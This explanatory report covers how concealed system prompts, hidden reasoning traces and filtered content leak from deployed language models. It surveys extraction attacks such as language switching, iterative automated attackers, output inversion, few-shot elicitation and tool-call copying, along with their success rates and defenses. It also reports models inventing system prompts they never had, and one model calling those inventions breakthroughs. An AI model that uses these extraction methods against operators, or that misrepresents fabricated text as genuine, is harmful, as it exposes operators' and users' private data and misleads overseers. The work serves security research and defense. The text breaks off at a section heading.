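# How hidden reasoning, concealed prompts and filtered content leak from deployed AI models

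## What deployed models conceal, and from whom

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers run such models on their own servers and sell access through chat applications and through an API, which lets developers' programs send requests to a model. Providers, and the businesses that build on their models, withhold much of the text a model handles from the person who asked the question. They hide the instructions the model works under, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and material that safety systems have blocked. Some of this text leaks anyway, and researchers have documented several ways this happens.

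Most of the concealed text comes from reasoning models, which write out their working step by step before they answer. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Users had earlier found that models did better on hard problems when told to "think step by step". *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the software developer Willison, traces that prompting pattern to a paper of May 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to do this working without a prompt, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on a US high-school mathematics contest, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with a single try at each. Accuracy rose further as o1 spent longer on the working. Because the working improves answers this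 much, the trace is useful to anyone who can read it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an airline runs a support assistant on a provider's model. The airline is the operator, which means it writes the assistant's instructions and pays the provider. A passenger asks for a refund and gives a name, a booking number and details of the illness that kept them at home.

The airline's program places a system prompt before that message. A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator or provider puts before the user's messages, often hidden from the user. This one might set the assistant's tone, list the refund rules and cap the compensation it may offer. In a provider's own chat application, the provider writes the system prompt. Over the API, there may be no system prompt beyond what the developer supplies. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) concluded this about OpenAI's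 and Anthropic's models in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, after trying to extract one.

Next the model writes its trace, which OpenAI tells developers to expect to run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes a model that restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the approaches that fail. The passenger's booking number and illness will probably appear in the trace next to the airline's cap on compensation, because the model restates the question and has to weigh these details together. If the assistant looks something up in the airline's database, the model may write more reasoning once the result comes back. A trace that the provider does not show to the user is hidden reasoning.

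An output filter may then check the text for content that the provider or operator does not allow. If the filter cuts an answer off partway, OpenAI's API marks the response as incomplete and gives the content filter as the reason. Anthropic can also redact parts of the reasoning for safety reasons, in which case it returns an encrypted block with no readable text.

The provider may also produce a reasoning summary, a shorter text that stands in for the trace. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The passenger sees a summary before the answer only if the airline has requested one and chosen to display it.

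The airline's program receives a usage report with the response. The report counts tokens for billing, including hidden reasoning tokens, which are charged like any other output. A sample response in Google's documentation page *Gemini thinking* has 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 tokens of output. OpenAI warns that a model can use its whole token allowance on reasoning, so that the developer pays for a response with no visible text. The program may also receive an encrypted reasoning block. This is a copy of the trace that the program can't read but sends back with its next request, so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

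| Part of the exchange | Author | Does the passenger see it? | Does the airline's program receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Operator or provider | Usually not | Yes, if the airline wrote it |
| User message | Passenger | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | Model | No | Only as an encrypted copy |
| Content stopped by the provider's filter | Model | No | A notice that the filter acted |
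| Reasoning summary | Often a second model | Only if the airline displays it | On request |
| Answer | Model | Yes | Yes |
| Usage report | Provider's server | Usually not | Yes |

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and what providers show now

When OpenAI announced o1, it gave monitoring as its main reason for hiding the model's reasoning trace. The company hoped to read traces for warning signs, such as a model manipulating its user, and thought this would work only if the model could write freely. It therefore could not train the trace to follow policy or to please readers. Such a trace may contain things a company would not publish, and OpenAI did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". It also listed user experience and competitive advantage as considerations, without elaborating on either. It conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages. To make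 up for them in part, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in the answer, and it showed users a model-written summary.

The monitoring argument supports less secrecy than it first appears to. It is a reason not to train on the trace, but a provider can monitor a trace whether or not users can read it. To justify hiding the trace, a provider must also judge that the raw text would harm or mislead readers, or that publishing it would create pressure to clean it up. The competitive reason justifies hiding it without either judgment. OpenAI remains interested in monitoring, and its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes watching traces as potentially far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. But OpenAI's current documentation explains the limits on reusing reasoning across models and accounts as safeguards against distillation,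 the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another.

Anthropic was more open at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, as described in the Amazon Web Services guide *Differences in thinking across model versions*. As of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other recent models return no readable reasoning by default. Developers can request a summary, but no setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic says the main benefit of this default is that answers start to appear sooner, and that it summarizes reasoning to prevent misuse. Several of these models may also refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API has a separate category for these refusals.

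OpenAI's practice with GPT-6.2 Astra is much the same. OpenAI keeps the raw trace, provides a summary only on request, and may require developers to verify their organization before they can get summaries from its latest models. Google returns only the final output by default for its Gemini 3 series and offers summaries as an option. Both companies report how many reasoning tokens the model used, so developers can tell how long the trace was without seeing it.

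The choice to hide a model's reasoning depends on who runs the model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reveal their reasoning traces. In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) observes that these can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep them apart from what users normally see. That is a fair reason to put the trace in a collapsed panel, but hardly a reason to encrypt it. OpenAI gives developers the raw trace from its own open-weight gpt-oss models but advises against passing it on, because the text may contain harmful material or expose rules from the developer's instructions (OpenAI, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*).

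### What the concealed text contains

Operators keep their instructions private partly because some rules work less well once customers know them. A passenger who has read the airline's cap on compensation, for example, will ask for exactly that amount. Competitors may also want to copy the wording of a good system prompt. Some prompts contain a secret and an order never to repeat it, the setup Green used for testing.

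Reasoning attracts a different kind of interest because it can be used for distillation, in which a "student" model learns from text supplied by a "teacher" model. Most distillation is unremarkable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over distillation without permission, which organizations define differently. OpenAI's definition covers any systematic and unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank, limits its definition to extraction that serves a foreign adversary or a company under an adversary's jurisdiction, which would exclude an American startup doing the same thing.

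Providers present unauthorized copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation lets a developer copy frontier capabilities without building equally strong safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same case. The worry is reasonable, and it also fits the providers' business interests. CNAS notes that their corporate strategies depend on having more capable proprietary systems than their competitors. Safety and commercial interest are both reasons to hide reasoning traces, so an outsider can't easily tell how much each one matters to providers.

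Filtered content is material that a model or an output filter withholds from the visible answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. Even when a model refuses a request, its reasoning trace may contain hazardous details that it worked through before declining. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of a paper that reports dangerous information in the reasoning behind answers that had safely rejected the request. In such cases, hiding the trace acts as a safeguard, whether or not anyone designed it as one.

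Personal data gets into the trace as a by-product of the model's work. The model restated the passenger's illness while working on the refund, and the provider hid it with the rest of the trace, though nobody at the airline or the provider had decided to conceal it. The passenger already knows about the illness but may not know that a second copy of this information exists, or that the airline's program now stores that copy in encrypted form.

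### Who might want it

A curious user has only the chat window and perhaps a few hours. They may want to read the system prompt or find out why the assistant turned down a request, and an approximate version is often enough. The usual method is elicitation, which means getting a model to write its hidden reasoning into text the user can see. The concealed text is in the model's context while it writes the answer, so the user doesn't have to break any encryption, and the protection depends partly on the model not repeating the text.

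A rival developer may also use elicitation, but it needs many accurate traces because a student model learns from large numbers of examples. A single trace is close to worthless for this purpose, and a loose paraphrase may teach the student the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) reports an organized effort of this kind. Because a rival needs so many traces, it is also easier to notice than a person who asks once.

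Someone seeking dangerous help wants a particular missing detail rather than a large volume of text. The detail may be a single paragraph that the model wrote in its trace and then left out of a refusal. Accuracy matters a great deal, because a garbled version could be useless. A defense that catches bulk collection might miss the request.

Ordinary web encryption hides the words passing between the passenger and the airline, but an eavesdropper on the network can still record the size and timing of the packets. These are a side channel, a measurable by-product that reveals something about concealed data. The eavesdropper generally wants the user's secrets and has little interest in the provider's. Ordinary users can exploit side channels too. Green points to the length of the encrypted reasoning blocks, the token count in the usage report and the model's response time, the last of which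 anyone with a chat window can measure. Providers could make some of these signals less precise, but a customer who pays by the token has good reason to want an exact count.

Developers often publish logs of their sessions, for instance to show how they built something. Anyone who later finds these logs may also get encrypted reasoning blocks whose contents the developers have never seen. According to the abstract that Schneier reprinted, researchers who decoded blocks from public repositories recovered personal information and credentials. This exposes the developers who posted the logs and anyone whose details the model restated.

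### Secrecy and harm

Experiments can show fairly directly whether concealed text stays secret, by measuring how much text comes out and how closely it matches the original. Whether keeping the text secret prevents harm is a separate question. The answer depends on what the person who wanted the text could have done without it, which varies a great deal from case to case.

How much of a secret has leaked and how much harm the leak does are separate questions. If the airline's cap on compensation leaks, the secret is completely lost, but the only damage is that customers bargain harder. With personal data, disclosure is most of the harm, so the two questions have nearly the same answer. This is almost as true of hazardous details that a model refuses to give, but some of those are also in libraries, and a leak adds only what the reader could not have found there.

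A provider could keep every reasoning trace secret and still supply a rival with useful training material through its model's ordinary answers. CNAS lists four ways to use a stronger model in training a weaker one: generating practice data, extracting reasoning traces, cleaning datasets and grading the weaker model's attempts. Only extracting traces depends on reading the stronger model's hidden reasoning. The traces may well be the most valuable of the four, and the Frontier Model Forum calls them a prime target, but how much a rival loses without them has to be measured.

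Secrecy also harms people who were not trying to obtain the hidden text. The airline pays for thousands of tokens it cannot inspect, and outside researchers lose a way to check how the model behaves. A passenger who is refused a refund cannot find out whether the model misread the booking or applied a rule that the airline never published.

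## How concealed system prompts come out

An airline's chatbot can apply the refund rules in its system prompt only if the model reads them. The system prompt and the passenger's message reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each part came from. The model calculates every token of its answer from everything earlier in the sequence, so any answer may depend on the system prompt. A conventional program can use a password without printing it because the programmer decides what gets printed, but in a language model the same process reads the instructions and writes the reply.

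Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's when the two conflict, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. This ranking is a learned tendency, so it can fail on requests unlike those in the training data. Even a model that always follows the ranking may reveal the prompt indirectly, through patterns in its ordinary answers or through reasoning that the user can see.

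### Getting the model to repeat its prompt

The early evidence was anecdotal, because users posted what they said were the instructions of Bing Chat and other products, but outsiders had no originals to compare them with. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) hid prompts they already knew, so they could check what they extracted. They took the prompts from three collections and tested them on 11 models. For each prompt, they sent up to 105 short requests for the text and used a small trained model to pick the reply most likely to be genuine. They counted an approximate success when a reply contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order. By that standard, they recovered 68% of prompts from Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, 95% from Llama-2-chat-70B, and 86% from GPT-4, where extraction cost less than a dollar per prompt.

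None of those prompts told the model to keep them confidential, but prompts in real products often do. Bing Chat's instructions told it to refuse to discuss them, but it still revealed them when the researchers asked in Japanese. The same request in English failed, probably because a filter was checking replies for the English wording.

Three years later the weakness is still common. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested all 363 text models listed in early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk the model into printing the code. The agent succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 were unavailable or could not hold a text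 conversation.

The 50 models that did not leak the code include many of the leading labs' newest, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Somewhat older models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, leaked it. Progress has not been steady, though, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 leaked the code when their predecessor, GPT-5, had not. The best models do seem much harder to crack. Late in the test, some 2,700 conversations with the most resistant models produced only one more leak.

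Switching languages often worked, as it had with Bing Chat. It played a part in 170 of 300 leaks, a total that includes four models released after the list was fixed. Most of the 170 involved French, but the agent tried French first and dropped each model once it had leaked, so the count is weak evidence of which language works best. The test may overstate how readily models leak, because printing the code once counted as a leak even if the model would usually refuse, and a model might protect a credit card number more carefully than a meaningless string. It may also understate the problem, because models that didn't leak were tested only against this agent's attempts.

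An attacker who keeps trying can extract a prompt that withstood earlier attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) planted three secrets in a system prompt and let an automated attacker learn from its failures over as many as 500 rounds of ten attempts. With only their default safeguards, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had done so by round 300. In a separate series on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, each single defense that relied on a model's judgment, such as a stern rule in the prompt or a model that screened incoming messages, failed in under 300 rounds.

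One defense in that series, a filter in ordinary program code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attempts. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI testing company Swept AI, conclude that operators should enforce security outside the model. The advice is sound, but the perfect score overstates the evidence for it, because the scoring looked for exact copies of the same text that the filter blocked. A translated or disguised copy could have escaped both. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had tested a similar filter and did count disguised copies. It stopped all plain requests, but when they asked for the text in altered form, they recovered between 68% and 80% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B. The much weaker Alpaca-7B leaked almost nothing because it could not alter the text as asked, so this kind of filter becomes less effective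 as models improve.

Instructing a model to keep its prompt secret gives little protection. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely extracted text matched the meaning of known prompts on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.72 with no protection and 0.68 with a simple order not to reveal the prompt. A long description of known extraction tactics lowered it to 0.59. For Claude Opus 4.5, the extracted text matched very slightly more closely with the simple order than with no protection.

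The length and complexity of a system prompt give it some accidental protection, but an operator can't count on that for long. An agent's system prompt may run to thousands of tokens, covering software tools, rules for using them and safety limits. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that an older extraction method recovered less as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. It also did worse when it could see only the final output, which is often all that an agent's user sees. They then built a method that reconstructs a prompt section by section, and it outperformed earlier methods on GPT-4o and on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers.

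### Working the prompt out from ordinary answers

A second model can sometimes infer a prompt from answers that look normal. *Language Model Inversion* (2023), by John X. Morris and colleagues, introduced the idea. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and these probabilities depend on the text that came before. Morris and colleagues trained a model to infer the prompt from these probabilities.

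Many commercial services do not release these probabilities, so Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, used a method that does not need them. They asked a chatbot harmless questions about itself, collected 64 short answers and trained a second model to reconstruct the hidden prompt from those answers. An operator cannot block such questions without also blocking legitimate customers.

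The method recovers meaning much better than wording. The researchers tested it on 29 real prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. Their reconstructions averaged only 6.4 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, but GPT-4o judged that 66% of them would produce output similar to the original's. A competitor might be able to imitate the airline's assistant with such a reconstruction, but could not rely on it for exact figures. It would also miss rules that apply only in rare cases, since these don't affect ordinary answers.

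Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, returned to probabilities and combined those from many steps. On one set of coding requests to Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 60% of the users' prompts word for word, against 17% for the best earlier method of this type. System prompts proved much harder, with BLEU scores of about 8 and 11 on two collections before any further training. They suspect that the model's training against revealing system prompts also makes them harder to infer. (Morris and Shmatikov have since applied inversion to hidden reasoning, with Tingwei Zhang, in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026).)

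Some newer models leak short secrets from their system prompts through their answers to unrelated tasks, even when they refuse to reveal them directly. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a random number in the system prompt of eight commercial models and told each model to protect it. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then gave the models harmless, unrelated tasks and trained a decoder for each model to guess the number from its answers. In the best configurations, the decoders recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6. Random guessing would get a four-digit number right once in 10,000 tries. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing useful about numbers with four or more digits.

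Fairoze and colleagues think that trying to protect the number exposes it. A model told to guard a value tends to avoid it in unrelated output, and over many answers the gap becomes visible. Across the eight models, those that avoided the value more strongly tended to leak more. For Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got about 5% of digits right when the instruction was terse, which is worse than chance, and 64% when it was a long, detailed confidentiality policy. An operator who responds to a leak by adding sterner warnings could make this kind of leak worse.

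This attack can't recover a whole prompt. The attacker has to know how many digits the secret has, and the prompt has to single it out for protection. The airline's cap on compensation would fit both conditions fairly well, because it is a short number that the model is strictly told to keep secret.

### Reasoning that mentions the prompt

When users can read a model's reasoning, they may learn about its instructions without trying to. In February 2025, users of Grok 3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, asked it who spread the most misinformation. Its displayed reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on the social network X that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that the company had reversed the change.

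Users could not have told from the answer alone whether the model left out Musk and Trump because of an instruction, its training, the articles it found or chance. The reasoning pointed to a specific instruction, and xAI confirmed that it existed. Hiding the reasoning would have protected the instruction, but it would also have concealed political interference that users had good reason to want to know about.

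Summarizing a model's reasoning may not stop a concealed prompt from leaking through it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) describes tests in which a system prompt contained a password and an order never to reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never disclosed the password in its answers to unauthorized users, but the password often appeared in the reasoning summaries that Google's API returned with those answers. Operators that show these summaries to customers need to apply the same checks to them as to the answers.

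### Prompts that never existed

In the Grok case, the company confirmed what users had found. Usually nobody confirms an extracted prompt, and a language model can write a convincing system prompt whether or not it has one. Matthew Green ran into this problem in the project behind *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Green had recovered a planted test secret from the length of a model's reasoning, and hoped to use the same signal to read the providers' system prompts letter by letter. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools refused to help, so Green used Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model, to run the experiments.

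Green got replies from the GPT and Claude models stating that they had system prompts and, after pressing further, got plausible texts of those prompts. Kimi's output described each text as a breakthrough. All of the texts were made up because, Green concluded, the models had no system prompt from the provider when accessed over the API. Green did not test the public chat applications, which do have one.

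That conclusion casts doubt on a claim in *Just Ask*. Zheng and colleagues report 100% success in extracting prompts from 41 commercial models, but in most cases they had no original to check against. They counted an extraction as successful when different approaches produced similar text. They reached the models through OpenRouter's API. If Green is right, the GPT and Claude models in the sample had no provider's prompt to extract, yet the extractions were counted as successful. A model can describe itself consistently because of its training, even without a prompt.

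The extracted texts fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues rate 68% of them as weak, meaning they contain little beyond a basic identity and generic principles about being helpful and harmless. Only Grok produced actual prompt text. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. In controlled runs, consistency tracked accuracy closely, but all of those runs had a real prompt to find, so they can't show what happens when there is none.

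Some extracted prompts closely match outside evidence of the real text. The prompt Zheng and colleagues extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for similarity with the one xAI had published. For part of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, their extraction scored 0.94 against instructions that others had recovered from the software itself. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito made a similar check in March 2024, after an Anthropic employee had posted Claude 3's system prompt. Their version lacked three sentences of the posted text and had one extra sentence. Because they got the same result in several languages, they suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the days between the post and their extraction.

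An extracted prompt can also score high on similarity to the original while reversing the operator's instructions. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming events. On a common measure of word overlap, a false version that tells the agent to refuse to do any of this scores 84 out of 100, while a version that keeps the meaning but changes the wording and layout scores 27.

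### Treating the prompt as public

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its 2025 list for language models has an entry on system prompt leakage. Serpa and colleagues quote the entry's central advice, that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". OWASP also advises operators not to use the system prompt as a security control, and to keep passwords, API keys and database details out of it.

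The case for this advice remains strong, although the newest models resist extraction far better than those of 2023. An operator may use a cheaper model now or switch to one later. One failed attack is weak evidence that the next will fail, and the number-guessing results show that a model can leak a value while refusing every request for it. The advice is also easy to follow for credentials. The airline's own program can hold the database password and look up bookings for the model, so the model never needs to see the password. The program can reject any refund above the cap, even if a passenger talks the model into approving it.

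The advice works less well for information that the model has to use, such as a negotiating strategy. The airline can enforce its cap in code, but if the model needs the cap to make offers, some passengers may learn it. The operator then has to decide whether it could accept the disclosure, and leave the information out if it could not.

Some companies have published their prompts. Anthropic began releasing those for its Claude applications in 2024, and xAI put Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. Users can then read what a company has told its model to do, and researchers can check extracted prompts against the original. However, the published text may be incomplete or out of date. One employee can quickly alter a prompt, as the unauthorized change to Grok 3 showed, so extraction remains useful as an independent check.

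These companies also have less to lose than most operators because their main asset is the model, which the prompt does not reveal. A small business that builds on someone else's model may have put much of its own work into the prompt, and a competitor who copies it can rent the same model. Strangers have posted what they say are the prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit, in public collections that Serpa and colleagues cite.

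A leaked prompt can also help an attacker plan the next step, because it may list an agent's tools and the exceptions to its safety rules. Li and colleagues propose measuring how much having the extracted prompt raises the success rate of a later attack. By this measure, their extractions beat those of earlier methods by an average of 6% on chatbots and 30.5% on agents. The larger gain on agents is a concern because a hijacked agent may send messages or change files.

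It is less clear how much a competitor gains from copying. Many agents now load "skills", which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) reports that users can extract these files from commercial agents, and that three simple defenses reduced the leaks but didn't stop them. But *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) finds that a weaker agent with an authentic copy of a skill may still be unable to carry it out. A stolen prompt or skill is therefore most useful to a competitor with access to an equally capable model. For many products, competitors can get that access by paying the same provider.

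## Models that repeat their hidden reasoning in visible text

For each request, a model writes a new reasoning trace, then a marker, then the answer. The provider's server shows the user only the text after the marker. Like a system prompt, the trace stays in the model's context while it writes the answer, so the model can repeat any of it in the answer, and the server will show that text to the user.

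Providers try to stop this with training, instructions, and filters on both requests and answers, as they do to protect system prompts. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, name refusals and both kinds of filter as obstacles to getting reasoning directly from a leading model. They avoided these by replaying encrypted reasoning blocks to a weaker model. Anyone who prompts a model to reveal its own reasoning has to get past them, and three studies published between June and September 2026 measured how often this works.

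### Comparing exposed reasoning with the original

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only send messages and read the visible replies. The attacker shows the model a few worked examples in which another model's reasoning appears in the visible answer, and the model tends to include its own reasoning in the same way. The researchers used open-weight models for their comparisons because they could record those models' hidden reasoning and check the exposed text against it. Their main target was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

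A model that seems to reveal its reasoning may be copying its internal trace or writing a fresh explanation. The unusual request used in the attack may also change how the model reasons. To tell these cases apart, Lu and colleagues collected three traces for each problem: the internal trace the model writes normally, the internal trace it writes under the attack, and the exposed trace in its visible answer.

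They compared the traces using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much of each text that series covers. "The passenger fell ill on Monday" and "On Monday the passenger fell ill" contain the same six words, but only four match in order, so the score is 0.67. A paraphrase scores much lower than a copy.

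On 500 problems, mostly in mathematics, the attack produced much closer copies than a plain request to repeat the reasoning:

| Texts compared (ROUGE-L) | Plain request | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed trace and internal trace from the same reply | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Normal internal trace and internal trace under the request | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Normal internal trace and exposed trace | 0.16 | 0.29 |

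The rise from 0.13 to 0.48 means that much more of the model's internal wording appeared in the visible answer. For full-length traces, the figure under attack was 0.62. But the attack also made the internal trace less like the one the model normally writes, so the exposed text is a better record of how the model reasons under attack than of how it normally reasons.

A further test casts some doubt on how much of the exposed text is copied. Lu and colleagues ran the attack several times on the same questions and compared each exposed trace with the internal traces from every run. A copied trace should match the internal trace from its own run far better than those from other runs, but the overlap was 0.197 for the same run and 0.181 for different runs. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that two ordinary traces a model writes independently for the same problem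 overlap by about 0.20, so the exposed text in this test looked much like another attempt at the problem. The gap between 0.197 here and 0.48 in the main experiment suggests that the amount of copying depends heavily on the set-up.

The amount of hidden reasoning exposed also varied between models. Google's Gemma-4-31B exposed about as much as Qwen3-14B, while the far larger Qwen3-235B exposed little, with an overlap of 0.19. Defenses that changed or screened prompts barely helped. Training Qwen3-14B to resist the attack lowered its overlap to 0.15, close to the level for a plain request, though its answers also got worse.

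### Training a student on exposed reasoning

For a rival developer, the exact wording of an exposed trace matters less than whether a student model can learn from it. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on exposed traces from Qwen3-14B that ended in the right answer. The student's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. On AIME 2025, a harder contest, it rose from 2.2% to 13.3%, the same score as a student trained on the real internal traces. Across five tests and two teacher models, students trained on exposed traces scored on average 96.7% as high as those trained on the real ones.

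That average includes one large gap, on mathematics questions from India's engineering entrance exam. The real traces from Qwen3-14B raised the student's score on these from 32.2% to 48.5%, but the exposed traces raised it only to 35.2%. The exposed text lacked most of what the student needed for those questions.

The paper also reports that exposed traces were about twice as useful as answers alone. This comparison overstates the benefit of the traces, because training on bare answers made the student worse, cutting its MATH500 score from 71.0% to 25.5%. Compared with the student before training, which is a fairer baseline, the traces produced a solid but much smaller gain, raising its average over the five tests from about 26% to 31.5%.

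The researchers write in the main text that they did not elicit reasoning from commercial models or train on their outputs, but an appendix describes them doing both with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A larger student model trained on the exposed text improved from 77.9% to 81.9% on MATH500 and from 11.1% to 22.2% on the 2025 AIME. This shows that the text was useful for training, but because Google does not release the internal trace, it is unclear whether the text was Gemini's own reasoning.

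### Near-exact copies

In August, a stricter study, *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens when a model uses a tool, meaning an outside program such as the airline's booking search. In an ordinary conversation, many providers discard the trace once the model has answered. But when the model calls a tool partway through its work, it has to keep its reasoning until the result comes back so that it can continue from where it stopped. An attacker who supplies the tool can read whatever the model sends to it, and the researchers got models to copy their earlier reasoning into that text.

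They counted an extraction as successful only if its length was within 10% of the original trace's and at least 90% of the original's tokens appeared in exactly matching stretches. They tested three Chinese models whose real traces they could inspect. On 360 test questions, their best method succeeded 66.4% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 41.9% with GLM-5.2 and 30.8% with Qwen3.5-Plus. When they tightened the length limit to 1% and raised the token match to 99%, it still succeeded 46.1% of the time with DeepSeek. Asking directly for the reasoning never succeeded, and the method of Lu and colleagues succeeded less than 2% of the time on each model.

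In one case, DeepSeek wrote 21,106 tokens of reasoning on a physics question, and the researchers recovered 21,109. Only three of the 1,132 lines differed, and only in the formatting of mathematical symbols. Independent attempts at a problem share so little exact wording that chance cannot explain such a match.

Models succeeded less often when traces were longer than 16,000 tokens. Most failures were copies that were too short because the models had condensed their reasoning, as they usually do when explaining themselves, and not because they had refused. As in the earlier study, the request may also have affected the reasoning, since the tool was already in the models' context while they worked. Their final answers matched their normal ones in 84% to 93% of cases, so the effect was probably modest.

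Qu and colleagues tested several defenses on 100 questions. Deleting the trace after the tool call stopped the attack completely, but it would also stop models from finishing work that depends on tools. An instruction to distrust tool output and keep reasoning private cut the attack's average success rate from 46% to 5%. After the attacker adapted, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time on average and 29% of the time on DeepSeek. Such instructions are far less effective at protecting system prompts. The researchers disclosed their findings to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and left lasting remedies, such as further training, to future work.

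### Checking a copy without the original

The same researchers attacked five commercial models: three from Google's Gemini Flash line, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They could not see the real traces, so they judged fidelity, the match between recovered and actual reasoning, using the number of billed reasoning tokens the API reported and, where available, the reasoning summary it returned.

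The token count gives the length of the true trace. On 400 questions, the share of recovered texts within 10% of the reported length ranged from 9.5% for Sonnet 4.6 to 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The longest had 33,463 tokens, against a reported 32,948. For both Claude models, about two thirds of the texts were off by 10% to 30%. Some of this error may come from the counting method, because companies divide text into tokens differently and the researchers had to use a public tool instead of the companies' own.

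The length test has a more serious problem. For each question the researchers collected several versions and kept the one closest to the reported length, so some agreement was built in. Panfilov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by feeding each trace they had recovered by replay back to the model that produced the original, so that the provider's own system counted its tokens. On 120 programming problems, this count usually tracked the original's closely. They call this a good indicator but accept that it cannot guarantee an exact match, since two different texts can have the same length.

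Qu and colleagues checked the content of the recovered text against summaries of the reasoning. They had GPT-5 nano break each summary into separate claims and look for support in the recovered text. Among texts of roughly the right length, the average share of supported claims ran from 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 99% for Opus 4.6. However, any competent solution to the same problem would support many of the same claims. The researchers also measured how many of a summary's words appeared in the recovered text. When they checked this measure against the real trace on open models, the correlation was 0.53 (1 would be perfect), so agreement with a summary is only a rough guide to fidelity.

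Fluent text can pass both checks and still be invented. Models learn from many examples of worked reasoning, so they can write convincing reasoning for a problem they solved some other way, just as they can invent a system prompt they never had. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang and colleagues deliberately train a model to do this, using a method called trace inversion. Confident self-correction and phrases such as "wait, is this true?" are easy to imitate.

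Unexpected details are somewhat better evidence. Text recovered from Gemini 3.5 Flash simulates a Google search for a chemistry question, then switches to Chinese in an attempt to identify the university textbook the question came from. Such details would be unusual in a polished answer. But they can also come from the attacker's request. The attack failed to recover the target trace from OpenAI's older o4-mini, but it returned fragments that Qu and colleagues present as raw reasoning. One fragment repeats a phrase from the researchers' request.

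The attack on o4-mini also produced a system prompt that matched one others had reported for the model's API. Green had concluded that OpenAI adds no system prompt of its own when its models are accessed through the API, but that may not have been true of every model.

### Reasoning written outside the hidden channel

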